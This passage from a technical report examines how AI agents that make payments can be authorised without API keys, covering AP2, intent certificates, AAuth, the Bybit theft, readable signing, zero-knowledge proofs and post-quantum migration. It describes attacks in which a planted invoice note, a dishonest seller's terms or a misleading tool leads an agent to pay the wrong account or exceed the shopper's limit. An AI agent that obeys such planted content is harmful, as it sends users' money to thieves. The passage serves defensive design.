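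| An attacker moved a purchase back to AP2 version 0.1, which lacks the newer replay defences | The agent accepted a web address that differed from the real one by a single character | Require an exact match |
| A fraudster with a stolen card skipped an extra identity check | Google's sample code let the agent write its own risk information | Accept risk information only if an authorised party has signed it |

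These are mostly familiar security mistakes, and careful developers could avoid them. The last one also departs from AP2's specification, which places risk information inside the signed payment mandate and has the trusted surface collect it. But a shop or bank that receives a valid mandate can't tell whether the other companies have made such mistakes.

The fifth demonstration concerns the limits AP2 relies on. A shopper asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and then leaves. One part of the agent is supposed to raise a warning if a proposed mandate exceeds the shopper's request. A software update has loosened that part's instructions, so it now accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify it.

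The seller exploits this by claiming in its terms that a $50 purchase may need headroom up to $80. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies the range into an open payment mandate that allows up to $80 and doesn't restrict who receives the money. The trusted surface shows the shopper the $80 maximum and the missing payee limit, but presents both as ordinary checkout allowances. The shopper sees a plausible explanation and no warning, and approves. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

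Every signature in this purchase is valid, and $80 is within the signed limit. The attack requires a fairly unusual combination of a careless update, a dishonest seller and a trusting shopper. Still, it shows that AP2's limits contain the damage only if the agent records them correctly. Aviv and colleagues want the trusted surface to display the exact maximum, point out when a mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and refuse a maximum above the shopper's own. For that last check, the shopper would have to give the $50 figure to the trusted surface directly, because a misled agent could report $80.

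## Can a signed intent capture what the user meant?

The shopper told an agent to spend no more than $50 on a camera but signed a mandate for $80, and every signature was valid. A request's meaning can be lost at three steps: when the person's words are turned into a structured statement, when that statement is shown to the person for signing, and when the service acts on the signed statement.

### "Pay my usual suppliers"

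Suppose the office manager doesn't mention invoice 1187 and simply tells the agent, "Pay my usual suppliers." A colleague who had worked at the firm for years would probably know what to do. A payments service can't act on that sentence, so a person or a program first has to turn it into something like this:

```
action:    create_payment
accounts:  A (Lindqvist Paper), C, D
invoices:  unpaid, due by 31 December
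limit:     500.00 EUR each, 2000.00 EUR in total
expires:   today, 18:00
```

Very little of this comes from the manager's words. Someone has to decide whether a supplier the firm used twice last spring counts as usual, and whether to pay a bill the manager is disputing. The 500-euro limit is a guess based on past invoices.

The statement may allow payments that the manager would reject if asked, and the agent can make them. It may also leave out payments that the manager would accept, and the service will refuse those. Signing the statement stops anyone from changing which payments it allows, but doesn't bring them any closer to the ones the manager would accept.

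### Deriving a certificate from the request

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a gateway that translates requests automatically. It produces an intent certificate, which is a short-lived record of what the user's request allows. Despite the name, the user doesn't sign it. Zhu and Wang also don't claim that it captures what the user was thinking, only that it interprets what the user said. The gateway works like this:

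1. It takes the user's own message, after confirming who sent it. Attachments, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls can't contribute to the certificate, because strangers may have written them.
2. Fixed rules, a language model or both turn the message into a certificate. This lists the kinds of action allowed, the records they may affect, any limits on the effects, a confidence score and an expiry time.
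3. The gateway removes unnecessary tools from the list that the agent sees. An agent asked to summarise this month's records wouldn't see a tool for exporting them.
4. It compares the values in each tool call with the certificate. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50, a call for 2,350 fails.
5. It then refuses the call, asks the user a question, saves a draft for review or carries out the action. High-risk actions always need a review.

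The note in the invoice file couldn't put account B into a certificate, but the manager's message doesn't contain account A. Unless the gateway also checks the firm's supplier records, the certificate won't restrict which account is paid, and the agent could still write "B" in the payment.

For requests with several parts, Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate allows only searching. The gateway issues the second after the user has chosen a record. "Pay my usual suppliers" could work the same way. The agent would first get permission to look up suppliers and unpaid bills, and could pay only after the manager had seen the list and had a chance to correct it, so the agent would not have to guess what "usual" means.

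### When the certificate is wrong

Zhu and Wang tested the whole system on 34 invented tasks, running each three times with three open-weight models. In the 198 runs that involved an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway carried out no unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. In the 108 ordinary runs, it completed no tasks without a review. Of these runs, 36 produced drafts for someone to approve, and 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed tool call. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

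The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence that certificates prevent them, because the researchers didn't run the same models without certificates. In a scripted test of 176 tasks, the underlying gateway carried out no unsafe actions even without certificates, because it saves risky changes as drafts.

In 24 of the 40 bad drafts, an attack had increased an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool had disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. A separate test of 55 requests per model points to the same weakness. The models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right records only 18% to 58%. Such a model would probably recognise "pay my usual suppliers" as a request for payments but choose the wrong suppliers.

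An incorrect certificate can't give the agent new powers, because each call must also satisfy the permissions that the firm has already set. If *K* is the set of actions those permissions allow, the agent can do only what is in both *S* and *K*. But if the certificate leaves out a limit, it doesn't narrow *K* in that respect. If the firm's key can pay any account, the agent is then as dangerous as it was with the key alone.

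Zhu and Wang also checked the recorded runs against stricter rules about limits. Bad drafts fell from 40 to zero, but useful ones fell from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules may work less well against new attacks.

### Fixed rules or a supervisor?

Intent certificates and Rich Authorization Requests both need someone to define the fields in advance. The advantage is that a program can then check an account number against a list and give the same answer every time, regardless of any persuasive story about a change of bank.

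Hardt accepts such checks for narrow questions, like whether an agent may read certain data. But he argues that attempts to define permissions for machines across many services "have not scaled". With Rich Authorization Requests, each client and service must agree on field names and structure, which works within one API but becomes unmanageable across many. He also cites User-Managed Access, an earlier standard for sharing data between organisations, whose adoption stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what permissions meant. He doubts that any policy program could judge whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip.

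AAuth therefore describes larger tasks in ordinary language, as missions. In Hardt's example, an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan for two adults, with a budget of "around $5k", and to suggest an itinerary before booking. The user can edit the text before approving it. The person server stores the approved version and puts its SHA-256 hash in the tokens the agent uses, so nobody can later substitute a different text. If the plans change, the agent submits an update, which the person server adds to the record without altering the original.

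The hash fixes the mission's wording, but someone still has to decide whether $5,400 is "around $5k". Hardt leaves this to a supervisor, who sees the mission, the agent's reasons and its earlier requests. The supervisor may be the user or a program acting for the user, including another AI agent. The protocol doesn't specify how the supervisor should decide. A payments company receives only the mission's hash, so it can't tell whether the payment was judged by a careful person or by a model that is easily misled.

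Suppose the office manager has approved the mission "Pay this month's bills from our usual suppliers", and the agent tries to pay invoice 1187. A fixed rule that lists account A allows the right payment at once and rejects account B. A supervisor would also allow account A, but might be persuaded to allow account B if the agent repeated the thief's story. Hardt forbids the person server from relying on the agent's words alone when the service has described the same operation, but the payments company's description would only confirm that the money was going to account B. His objection about vocabularies is also weak here, because payment services already agree fairly well on what a payee, an account, an amount and a currency are.

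Suppose Lindqvist Paper wants a 2,400-euro deposit before it prints the firm's catalogue. A rule with a 500-euro limit would reject the payment, though the manager may well want to make it. Raising the limit to 2,500 euros would also allow every other payment up to that size. Whether the deposit is reasonable depends on whether the firm ordered a catalogue, what the two companies agreed and whether the supplier seems likely to deliver. A supervisor can check these things or ask the manager, which is much easier than writing a rule for every possible deposit.

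The firm could use both methods, since AAuth already treats a mission as a restriction on top of each service's own rules. The supervisor could advise the manager on the deposit but could not approve a new account number.

### The Bybit theft

A correct statement doesn't help if the person signing it sees something else. In February 2025, thieves exploited such a mismatch to steal more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in an Ethereum wallet that needed signatures from at least three people. The signers reviewed transactions in a web application called Safe{Wallet} and signed them in their own wallets.

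Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and added malicious code to the web application. According to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*, they planted it on 19 February, two days before the theft. The code left other customers' transactions alone. When one of Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, the code replaced the transaction just before it reached the signer's wallet. After the signature, the code restored the original details on the page.

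| | What the web page probably showed | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A program written by the attackers |
| Amount | A sum of ether, Ethereum's currency | Zero |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary transfer | 1, run the program with access to the wallet's own settings |

The attackers' program had a function called "transfer" that instead changed the setting that determines which program controls the wallet, giving the attackers control of everything in it. NUS FinTech Lab's *Is the Bybit $1.5B Hack Crypto's Biggest Wake-Up Call* reports that the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

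The signatures were genuine, and the blockchain executed the transaction exactly as signed. The signers' own wallets may well have displayed the real transaction, but mostly as long strings of letters and digits. Rivas and colleagues compare the real and false versions side by side, and the two versions are easy to confuse. The most important difference was a 1 instead of a 0 in the field for the type of operation. Even someone who noticed it might not have worried, because Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for readable messages, lets a wallet label each field, but the labels don't show what instructions packed inside a field would do.

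Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that compared transactions with fixed rules might have prevented the theft. A rule that allowed only transfers to Bybit's own wallets would have been enough, however many people had approved the transaction. They also think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could make transfers but couldn't run other programs.

### Readable signing displays

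In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard called Clear Signing. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) names the Bybit theft as an example of the losses the standard should help prevent. The standard relies on *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft specification for files that describe transactions in plain language.

The developer of a blockchain program writes a file that specifies how a wallet should display each function. Suppose the manager pays Lindqvist Paper in USDT, a digital token tied to the dollar. The raw transaction contains the number `480000000` and a long address. The file's template, "Send {value} to {to}", and its formatting rules let the wallet display "Send 480 USDT to Lindqvist Paper". The wallet must first check that the file applies to the program in the transaction. *ERC-7730 Standard*, from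 Ledger, the wallet maker that began the project, says that the signing device itself verifies the display. A compromised web page therefore can't change what the device shows.

With this system, Bybit's signers could have seen a routine transfer described in a sentence, while the attackers' transaction would have involved a program with no trusted description. The missing description would have given the signers a much better reason to stop, but they would still have had to refuse to sign.

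Attackers may now try to falsify the descriptions. Castillo and colleagues warn that someone could submit a misleading file to a public registry or give a worthless token the name "USDT". A token's name could also include the words "to vitalik.eth", making the payment appear to go to someone else. Clear Signing lets independent reviewers vouch for a file, and Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* notes that each wallet decides which sources to trust. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* warns that extending the system to millions of programs and dozens of wallets will be difficult. This is much like Hardt's objection to shared vocabularies, although here each program needs only one description for all wallets.

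A readable sentence could also omit the detail that matters most for invoice 1187, the account number. "Pay 480 euros to Lindqvist Paper" looks the same whether the money goes to account A or account B. Castillo and colleagues recommend displaying the full address beside any name, and the office manager's device should also display the account number.

### Proving that a payment follows the rules

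After the manager signs, the payments company still has to act on the statement correctly. It can verify the signature and use the signed values, but it can't check the payment against a policy it has never seen. The firm might not want to reveal its supplier list or spending limits.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In this case, the statement is that a particular request satisfies a particular policy. The agent's software creates a proof that it knows private values for which all of the following hold:

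> *id* = Commit(*sk*, *ρ*)
>
> *h*₁ = *H*(*q*)
>
> *h*₂ = *H*(*c*)
>
> *P*(*a*, *q*, *c*) = 1

The first line ties the proof to the agent, whose public identifier *id* comes from a secret key *sk* and a random number *ρ*. The next two lines tie the proof to the request *q* and to the context *c*, such as the current risk level. In the last line, *P* is the policy and *a* is private information, such as the firm's spending limits. A result of 1 means the request satisfies the policy.

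The payments company sees *id*, the two hashes, a policy version identifier, a nonce and a time. It verifies the proof, then checks separately that the nonce is new and the time is acceptable. It has to see the payment to make it, so it can also hash the payment and compare the result with *h*₁. A proof for account A therefore wouldn't work for account B, and the supplier list would stay private.

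The prototype ties a proof to an agent and to a hash of the agent's whole plan, but leaves out the context and the policy identifier. On a desktop computer, creating a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking one took 309, including program startup. Each proof was 805 bytes. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that creates one proof for a whole plan, but it might for one that needs a new proof for every tool call.

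These times are for a very simple policy, whose proof has to satisfy only 531 equations. A more complex policy would take longer to prove. Computing a SHA-256 hash inside such a proof normally takes tens of thousands of equations, so the prototype probably computes the plan's hash outside it. If so, the proof alone doesn't establish that the plan checked against the policy is the same plan that was hashed.

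The prototype also needs new cryptography. Its proof's security depends on a mathematical structure called an elliptic curve, in this case BN254 (also called bn128). Drake and Sanso (December 2026) warned in *A security warning about the BN254 curve* that people should now treat this curve as insecure, even against attackers without quantum computers. The proposal itself would work with other curves or proof systems.

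Even with sound cryptography, a valid proof can support the wrong decision if the equations don't match the policy the organisation intended, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out. Suppose the firm wants to pay only accounts that someone has confirmed by phone, but the equations allow any account in its supplier records. If a colleague has copied account B into those records from the thief's letter, the agent can produce a valid proof for a payment to the thief. The payments company would also be less likely to notice the mistake, because the proof hides the records.

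A proof also can't show that the service carried out the request it approved. A fault in the payments company's software could send the money elsewhere after the proof had passed. Circumstances can also change between the check and the payment, for example if a colleague pays the invoice by hand. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest using verifiable receipts or secure hardware to provide evidence of what ran. The firm's software could compare a signed receipt with the manager's intent and report any difference, but only after the money had gone.

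## What would it take to replace API keys?

Looking up an API key takes a payments company almost no resources. Checking signatures takes more computing and bandwidth, the company has to store used nonces, and someone has to manage the public keys. If the company that pays invoice 1187 handles 10,000 requests a second and requires a signature on every one, it has to check 10,000 signatures a second.

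### Ten thousand signatures a second

The customers' machines do the signing, so the company pays only for the checking. Prakash's measurement of 0.049 milliseconds to check one signed token gives a rough idea of the cost:

> 10,000 × 0.049 ms = 490 ms of computing per second

That is about half of one processor core. If the service checks both the office manager's signature on the intent and the runtime's signature on the request, it needs a whole core.

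The amount of bandwidth a signature uses depends on the algorithm. Ed25519 is a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm. ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version of a newer US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Signatures have to be encoded as text to go in HTTP headers, which makes them about a third longer.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
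| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Signature written as text | 88 bytes | 3,228 bytes |
| Added traffic at 10,000 requests a second | 0.88 MB a second | 32 MB a second |
| Added traffic in a day | 76 GB | 2.8 TB |

With either algorithm, the list of the parts of the request the signature covers and the hash of the body add roughly 240 bytes. An Ed25519 signature is smaller than this added data, while an ML-DSA-44 signature is probably several times larger than the payment request it protects.

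The difference grows when a request carries several signatures. An AAuth request includes the agent's signature and an agent token, which contains the agent's public key and the provider's signature. The two signatures and the key total 160 bytes with Ed25519 and 6,152 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Encoded as text, the ML-DSA-44 values take up nearly 9 kilobytes, which exceeds the default 8-kilobyte limit on request headers in Apache Tomcat, a common web server.

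The list of used nonces also grows with traffic. At 10,000 nonces per second, ten-minute intents can produce a list of 6 million entries. At 100 bytes each, these take up 600 megabytes, which fits in one computer's memory. Keeping them for 48 hours, as UCP recommends, would take 1.7 billion entries and about 170 gigabytes. Storage is cheap, but it is harder to maintain one shared list that every server can check quickly.

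This overhead shrinks if the company requires signatures only for requests that change something, as Ripple does. If one request in twenty does, the service checks 500 signatures a second, ML-DSA-44 adds 1.6 megabytes a second, and the 48-hour list holds 86 million entries.

### Looking after the keys

Suppose the company's customers run a million agents, each with its own key pair. The public keys take up 32 megabytes with Ed25519 and 1.3 gigabytes with ML-DSA-44, so storing them is easy. Replacing them takes more work. To replace a key safely, the customer registers a new public key, and the agent switches to it while the service accepts both. The service removes the old key after the last intent signed with it has expired. If every key lasts 90 days, the service handles about 11,000 replacements a day, and if one in a hundred goes wrong, about 110 agents stop working each day.

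Customers may therefore put it off, just as they do with API keys, and a stolen private key would then keep working.

AAuth avoids most of this work, because the service needs only the agent provider's few public keys. An agent can have a new key every morning without the payments company doing anything. But the company has to trust the provider, since a thief who stole the provider's private key could create agents that pass every check.

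Revoking a key is slower than it sounds. A service that checks an AAuth token doesn't ask the issuer whether the token is still good, so it learns of a revocation only if someone sends it one. Hardt gives the longest time that a token can keep working if the message never arrives:

| Token | Longest remaining life |
|---|---|
| Resource token | 5 minutes |
| Person token or auth token | 1 hour |
| Agent token shown directly to a service | 24 hours |

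When an agent shows its agent token directly to a service, the mode meant to replace API keys, nobody can send that service a revocation for the token. An agent making ten payments a minute could make 14,400 in a day, so a payments company should keep its own list of blocked agents and check it on every request. Hardt advises anyone who needs to cut off access immediately to issue shorter-lived tokens.

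### The post-quantum problem

Ed25519 is secure only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. Ordinary computers can't do this by any published method, but a large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. RSA and P-256, another common elliptic curve, have the same weakness. An attacker with such a computer could work out every customer's private key from the company's list of public keys, which is harmless if it leaks today. Short-lived intents wouldn't help, because the attacker could sign new ones.

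ML-DSA relies on a different kind of mathematics, based on grids of points called lattices. Nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on it at the standard's key sizes. The US government has been moving towards it for years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order brought the deadline for federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030.

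The subject became more urgent in December 2026 for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They stated that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

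The statement therefore doesn't show that Ed25519 or any other particular signature scheme is broken. Three days earlier, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US agencies confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, but they didn't name an algorithm either.

Cryptographers have tried to work out the rest from a technical advisory that the NSA issued the same day. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including Ed25519 and P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory tells organisations to look for those curves in their systems, but allows RSA and the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without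 any new attack. This weakens Valsorda's inference but doesn't refute it, and the public wording can't settle the question. Both agree that organisations should move to the new standards faster.

### Being able to change algorithm

Relying on ML-DSA alone would also be risky. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses. (According to the joint statement, the December findings are unrelated.) *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), concludes that the attack would take vastly more computation against ML-DSA than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it doesn't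 break lattice-based cryptography, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and Otto reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. No production system used HAWK, but a payments company that had adopted it early for its smaller signatures would have had to replace every customer's key.

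A service can prepare by recording an algorithm with each public key, letting customers register keys for two algorithms at once, and being able to refuse the old algorithm from a chosen date. The ability to refuse the old algorithm matters most. Hurst points out that a program that checks website certificates is still exposed after it starts trusting a new key if it also trusts a forgeable old one. Similarly, a payments service that accepts either Ed25519 or ML-DSA signatures is only as secure as the weaker of the two.

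Requiring both signatures on the same intent has the opposite effect, because a forger would have to break both algorithms. CIRG encourages such hybrids. An Ed25519 signature adds only 64 bytes to an ML-DSA-44 one, so a company that already accepts the size of ML-DSA-44 has little reason to leave Ed25519 out. The group also advises using the highest security level an application can support, which makes signatures larger. Those of ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, are 4,627 bytes long.

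Hardware may be the slowest part to change. A security chip that can sign only with P-256 cannot produce an ML-DSA signature, even if the payments company updates its software. Hurst suggests asking suppliers how a device changes its algorithm before buying it, since the change may require replacing the circuit board. Hurst mentions DNSSEC, a system of signatures for internet addresses, as a warning about timetables. US agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it.

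### Short-lived tokens from workload identity

A cheaper way to get rid of API keys is to give each program a credential that expires before a thief can do much with it. A workload is a running program, such as an agent's runtime, and a workload identity system issues credentials based on what the program is and where it runs. SPIFFE, a widely used set of specifications for this, works roughly as follows:

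1. The firm registers a rule, for example that the program in a certain container on a certain group of servers is `invoice-agent`.
2. When the runtime starts, it asks a small identity program on the same server for a credential. It doesn't need a password.
3. The identity program asks the operating system or the container platform which program is calling, and compares the answer with the rules.
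4. If they match, the runtime receives a signed certificate or token that contains its name and often lasts about an hour.
5. The runtime shows this to the service, or exchanges it for one of the service's own access tokens, and gets a new one before the old one expires.

Developers never handle a secret, so nobody can paste one into a configuration file. The npm registry offers package publishers something similar. The build system confirms a release job's identity to npm, which gives the job a credential for that release only.

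A million agents renewing every hour would need only 278 new tokens a second, and the payments company wouldn't need a list of nonces. The approach does much less than a signed intent about some of the ways in which static keys have failed:

| Failure | Short-lived token | Signed intent from the manager's device |
|---|---|---|
| Secret stolen | A stolen token soon expires | A stolen intent allows only the same payment, once |
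| Holder manipulated | No help | Stops a payment to account B, if the firm's records are right |
| Permission too broad | Helps only if the issuer also narrows the permission | Allows one action |
| Actor unclear to the service | Identifies the program | Identifies who approved, but not which agent delivered it |

Short-lived tokens greatly reduce the risk from theft, since leaked API keys often work for years. But a thief who controls the server can keep requesting new tokens, and moving money takes only a few seconds.

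Short-lived tokens are probably enough when an agent only reads data that isn't very sensitive, or makes changes that are easy to undo. They also suit programs that call each other inside one company. Hardt objects that workload identity stops at the edge of the company and doesn't help a tool on a developer's laptop. The first point is a little too strong, because two organisations that use SPIFFE can agree to accept each other's credentials. But they have to arrange this in advance, and an agent can't do that with a new service it finds while running.

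### Moving over in stages

A payments company can't switch off every API key on the day it starts checking signatures. Hardt designed AAuth so that agents and services can adopt it separately. An agent that starts signing its requests can keep sending its API key, and a service that doesn't support AAuth ignores the extra headers.

In the first stage, the company checks any signatures it receives but still accepts every request with a valid key. This gives no protection yet, because a thief with the key can leave out the signature. But it reveals mistakes, such as a gateway that rewrites the body or a clock that runs ten minutes slow. If these mistakes made one signature in a thousand fail, a company that handled 10,000 requests a second and enforced signatures from the start would reject ten legitimate requests a second.

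AAuth can also connect the agent's new identity to the firm's existing account. When the agent first calls, the service can send the office manager to its login page to link the two. After that, the service recognises the agent by its signature, and the firm no longer needs the API key for that purpose.

The company then requires signatures for irreversible actions, which for a payments service means sending money. The rule must also cover changes that would let a thief get round it, such as adding a payee, raising a limit or registering a new public key. Otherwise someone with a stolen API key could register their own public key and start signing. An API key that can only read invoices may stay in use for much longer. If the company makes an action reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions, that action no longer needs a signature.

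AAuth's simplest mode isn't enough for this stage, because it only identifies the agent. For payments, the company should also require the signature to cover a hash of the request body and the manager to approve any new payee's account.

Finally, the company retires the keys. Even after honest programs stop sending them, a forgotten key in a public file works until the service refuses it. The company can contact customers whose programs still use keys, then switch the keys off for an hour at a time on announced dates to find forgotten scripts before the final deadline. The main benefit arrives only when both sides use signatures and the service has stopped accepting the key, so Hardt's claim that adoption needs no coordination between the parties is true only of keeping the system running.

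### Services that accept only keys

Many services will continue to accept only API keys. A firm that uses such a service can't make it change, but can put a gateway between its agents and the service. The agents sign their requests, and the gateway checks each request against the manager's intent. If the request passes, the gateway adds the key and forwards it. This gateway is a credential broker that also requires signatures. An agent can use AAuth with a similar intermediary for services that offer only OAuth.

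The firm gets most of the protection against its own agents' mistakes, along with a signed record of each approval. But a thief who copies the key from the gateway can still use it from anywhere, unless the service lets the firm restrict it to the gateway's network address. The gateway does make the key easier to replace, since the firm has only one copy to change.

### Where the standards stand

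Published standards or specifications already cover signed requests (RFC 9421), tokens tied to a key (DPoP), detailed permissions (Rich Authorization Requests) and post-quantum signatures (ML-DSA). Replacing API keys would also require a general format for a signed intent that a payments company, a hosting provider and a package registry would all accept, and no such format exists yet.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. The draft paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing standards to agents, and doesn't define a new protocol. The FIDO Alliance has made the most progress on intents, but it is still turning AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent into standards, and both concern payments.

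The IETF's WIMSE working group deals with how programs on different systems prove their identity to each other. Its drafts include a way to sign requests between these programs using RFC 9421. With these signatures, the payments company could check which internal program had sent a payment to its ledger, but not whether the office manager wanted it. AAuth is still one person's draft, and version 11 expires on 29 March 2027 unless Hardt replaces it. A company that builds on AAuth now should expect to change its software.

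### Keeping signed records as evidence

Suppose the firm discovers six months later that 480 euros went to account B. The payments company may no longer be able to check the agent's signature, because AAuth's agent keys don't last long and providers remove old public keys from the lists they publish. Hardt describes an AAuth signature as proof at the time of the request, which isn't long-term evidence by itself.

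He recommends saving the evidence while the service can still check it: the signed request, the key or token that came with it, the result of the check and a timestamp from a trusted source. The service can also save a copy of the provider's public key, or add each record to a log that reveals later tampering. At 500 signed changes a second, each with a kilobyte of details and an ML-DSA-44 signature, the records would take up about 150 gigabytes a day.

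Timestamps also protect old records if a signature algorithm is broken. Once anyone can forge Ed25519 signatures, an Ed25519 signature on an undated record proves very little. A timestamp shows that the record existed before forgery became possible, provided the timestamp's own signature is still secure. These archives create a privacy risk, because someone who obtained them could use an agent's key to trace its activity across services.

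### Who answers for a signed payment

Good records narrow a dispute about invoice 1187 considerably:

| What the records contain | What this establishes | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| No valid signature | The company paid without the evidence it required | Whether the firm asked for the payment in some other way |
| The manager's intent for account A, and a payment to B | The company didn't carry out the intent | Whether its own software or an intruder caused this |
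| Only the runtime's signature, for account B | The firm's agent sent the request | Whether the firm must answer for an agent that a stranger misled |
| The manager's signature, for account B | Someone used the manager's key to approve B | Whether it was the manager, and whether the screen showed B |

With an API key, all four cases could leave the same log entry. But a signature ties an action only to a key, and something else has to tie the key to a person or company. Hardt warns that an AAuth person token shows a service that it is dealing with the same person as before, but doesn't verify anyone's legal identity. AAuth's person server must link each agent to exactly one person, so that somebody is accountable for what the agent does, but a court wouldn't have to accept that this link settles who pays for the loss.

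The law may not treat a valid signature as decisive either. Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment company's record that someone used a customer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. Businesses can agree to give up this protection, although countries may treat very small firms like consumers. If the firm's contract makes it responsible for everything its registered keys sign, it may have to bear the loss from the planted note, even though the office manager never approved account B. Before it registers a key, the firm should therefore agree with the payments company who pays when an agent is misled, a key is stolen or the payments company fails to check a signature. It needs a similar agreement with the agent's supplier, whose software may hold the signing key.
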